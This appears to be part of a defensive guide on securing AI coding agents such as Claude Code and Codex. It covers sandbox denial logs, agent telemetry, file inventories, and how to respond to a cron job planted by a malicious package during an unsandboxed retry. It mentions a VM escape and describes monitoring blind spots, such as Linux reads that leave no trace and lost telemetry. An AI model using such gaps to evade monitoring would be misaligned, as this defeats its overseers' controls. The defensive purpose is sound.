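Ten probes cover only ten routes, on one machine with one set of settings. They can catch a missing package or a misplaced rule, but they don't test for kernel exploits or check hooks and MCP servers that run outside the sandbox. They also wouldn't detect harmful edits to files the agent is allowed to write.

Even sound probes like these would probably have missed SharedRoot, the escape from Claude Cowork's virtual machine, because only the virtual machine's root account could access the Mac's disk. Maya therefore has to check which files and services are just outside the limit, as well as whether an ordinary command can cross it.

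### Logs of refused access

Denied requests can reveal an attack or a rule that is too strict, but the available logs depend on the sandbox. On macOS, `codex sandbox macos` has a `--log-denials` option for tests. For other sessions, Agent Safehouse's *Debugging Sandbox Denials* gives commands that search the system log, including this one for the last two minutes:

```
/usr/bin/log show --last 2m --style compact --predicate 'process == "sandboxd"'
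```

Linux can log Landlock denials through its audit system. Salaün demonstrates this with a command that tries to overwrite `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of accounts, from a sandbox that may write only to `/tmp`. The log contains the path and the missing right, `fs.write_file`. It also contains an earlier, unrelated refusal for `/dev/tty`, the terminal device. Harmless refusals like that are common enough that one denial isn't evidence of an attack.

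When the sandbox ends, the kernel logs the total number of denials, including any it didn't record individually. If the total is higher than the number of recorded denials, a filter hid some of them.

These records don't help much with Claude Code or Codex on Linux, since both now rely on bubblewrap for file limits. According to vx's *src/exec/sandbox-runtime.ts*, Anthropic's sandbox runtime records violations on macOS but not on Linux. On macOS, vx, which runs tasks inside the runtime, fails a task if it finds any violations. On Linux, a hidden file looks absent, so a program that tries to read Maya's key, gets an error and carries on may leave no trace. The developers plan to detect such reads with `strace`, a tool that records system calls. Until then, an empty log on Linux isn't evidence that no program tried to get past the sandbox.

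### Agent telemetry

Operating-system logs can show that a process changed a file, but not why the agent started that process. To find the reason, OpenAI uses Codex's logs of user requests, approval decisions, tool results and network decisions. When security software on an employee's computer flags something Codex did, an AI triage agent uses these logs to reconstruct what the user asked for and what happened next. The security team then reviews the triage agent's analysis to separate expected behavior and honest mistakes from real threats.

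Codex exports these logs through OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring data, but only if someone turns the feature on. If Codex runs with network access off, the export can't reach the collector server that stores the logs. Codex sends events in batches and finishes sending them when it shuts down, so killing a session abruptly may lose its last events.

Tool logs may not list every file a command changes. If an install script changes twenty files, the log may show only the `npm ci` command and part of its output. The logs can also contain secrets that a command printed. OpenAI advises treating tool output as sensitive and sending it only to a collector the user controls. The logs omit prompt text by default, although OpenAI includes it in its own deployment.

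### Comparing an inventory before and after a run

An inventory catches changes that neither kind of log would show. Before a session, Maya records her scheduled jobs and a checksum of each file that could run code later. A checksum is a short value that changes if the file's contents change. A small version for her laptop could look like this:

```
{
  crontab -l
  systemctl --user list-unit-files --type=timer
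  find -L ~/.bashrc ~/.profile ~/.ssh/authorized_keys \
    ~/.config/systemd/user ~/shop/.git/hooks ~/shop/.git/config \
    ~/shop/.mcp.json ~/shop/.vscode ~/shop/scripts/backup.sh \
    -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k 2
} > ~/inventory/before.txt
```

The list includes `backup.sh` because her existing cron job runs it. She keeps the inventory outside the agent's write scope and makes a second one, `after.txt`, when the session ends.

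Let $I_0$ be the lines of the first inventory and $I_1$ the lines of the second. New entries appear only in $I_1 \setminus I_0$ and deleted ones only in $I_0 \setminus I_1$. A changed file appears in both, with different checksums. The `diff` command prints these lines. Suppose Monday's session gives Maya three differences:

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crontab | Nightly backup | Nightly backup, and a job that runs `~/.cache/shop-sync/run` at 3:17 every morning |
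| `.git/config` | `a41b…` | `77de…` |
| `.mcp.json` | No file | `e3b0…` |

Maya opens `.git/config` and finds only a server address that she added that afternoon. The third changed file, `.mcp.json`, appears to be empty, because its checksum starts with `e3b0…`, as the SHA-256 checksum of an empty file does. A change with content would be more serious, since `.mcp.json` can tell Claude Code to start helper programs. On Linux, Claude Code creates empty read-only placeholders to stop commands from creating protected files, and it can leave them behind if someone kills a session. Maya can run `claude doctor`, which lists these leftovers, to confirm the explanation and then delete the file.

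Nothing explains the cron job. The session's history shows that she approved an unsandboxed retry of `npm ci`, which ran a new package's install script with her full access.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), official guidance from the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as anything observable on a computer and an incident as something that endangers information or systems without authorization, or breaks security rules. Maya has three events, and she should treat only the cron job as an incident.

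An inventory can miss changes in places it doesn't list, and changes that were made and undone between the two snapshots. Checking every persistence location takes longer, but a script can do it each time.

### Responding to a planted job

NIST no longer publishes a fixed procedure for handling incidents because the details change too often and vary too much between systems. Nelson and colleagues instead describe broader tasks, including containing the incident, eradicating its cause and recovering. For a planted job on one laptop, those tasks suggest the following order. At a company, Maya should call the security team before she does anything beyond disconnecting the machine.

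Maya disconnects the computer from every network and stops using the agent. Disconnecting prevents further uploads, but cron can still run the job at 3:17. If she can't finish copying the evidence by then, she can stop cron from a separate administrator account. Typing an administrator password while logged in to her own account is risky, because the install script could have replaced `sudo` with a program that captures the password.

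Before deleting the cron job, she preserves the evidence by copying the crontab, the script, both inventories, the list of running processes, the system logs and the agent's session history to an external drive. The script could show where the job sends data and what else it installed. She shouldn't run the script to see what it does, or let the same agent investigate, since the agent's memory or settings may have changed too.

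**Maya should search every persistence location before removing anything.** These include all the locations in the earlier table, along with the agent's memory, skills and scheduled tasks. She should then remove everything she finds together, because one planted job may be there to restore another, and malicious packages such as TrapDoor's use several methods at once. Starting the computer from a clean USB drive is safer for this, because the programs on her normal search path may no longer be trustworthy. She also has to check any commits the agent pushed, since they could carry the change to colleagues or the CI server.

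Maya should **rotate her credentials**, which means canceling each password, key or token and issuing a new one. She has to replace everything the least restricted command could read, even without evidence that it did. The retry ran without a sandbox, so the list includes her SSH key, cloud credentials, the shop's database password and the login tokens for her agents. Denial logs can't shorten the list because they record only refused reads. She should do this from another computer, because whatever is still running on the laptop could steal the replacements. She should also check her online accounts for new keys or tokens that an intruder may have added using the old ones.

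Maya should rebuild the machine if the malicious code may have gained root access. Passwordless `sudo`, access to Docker or an unpatched kernel flaw would be enough reason to suspect it. Code running as root can alter the tools she uses to inspect the machine, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the machine is clean. She should erase the disk, reinstall the system from a trusted source and restore documents from a backup made before Monday's session. Copying back the whole home directory could restore a planted startup file, and copying back `node_modules` could restore the malicious package. If the code had no way to gain root access, cleaning up the account is usually enough, though a rebuild is still sensible when she can't tell.

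Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing lessons as soon as a team identifies them, without waiting for recovery to finish. Maya should warn her colleagues about the package on the first day, because they may install it that afternoon. Before using the agent again, she should turn off unsandboxed retries and rerun the probes. After that, any install script that needs access outside the project will fail, and she can look into why.
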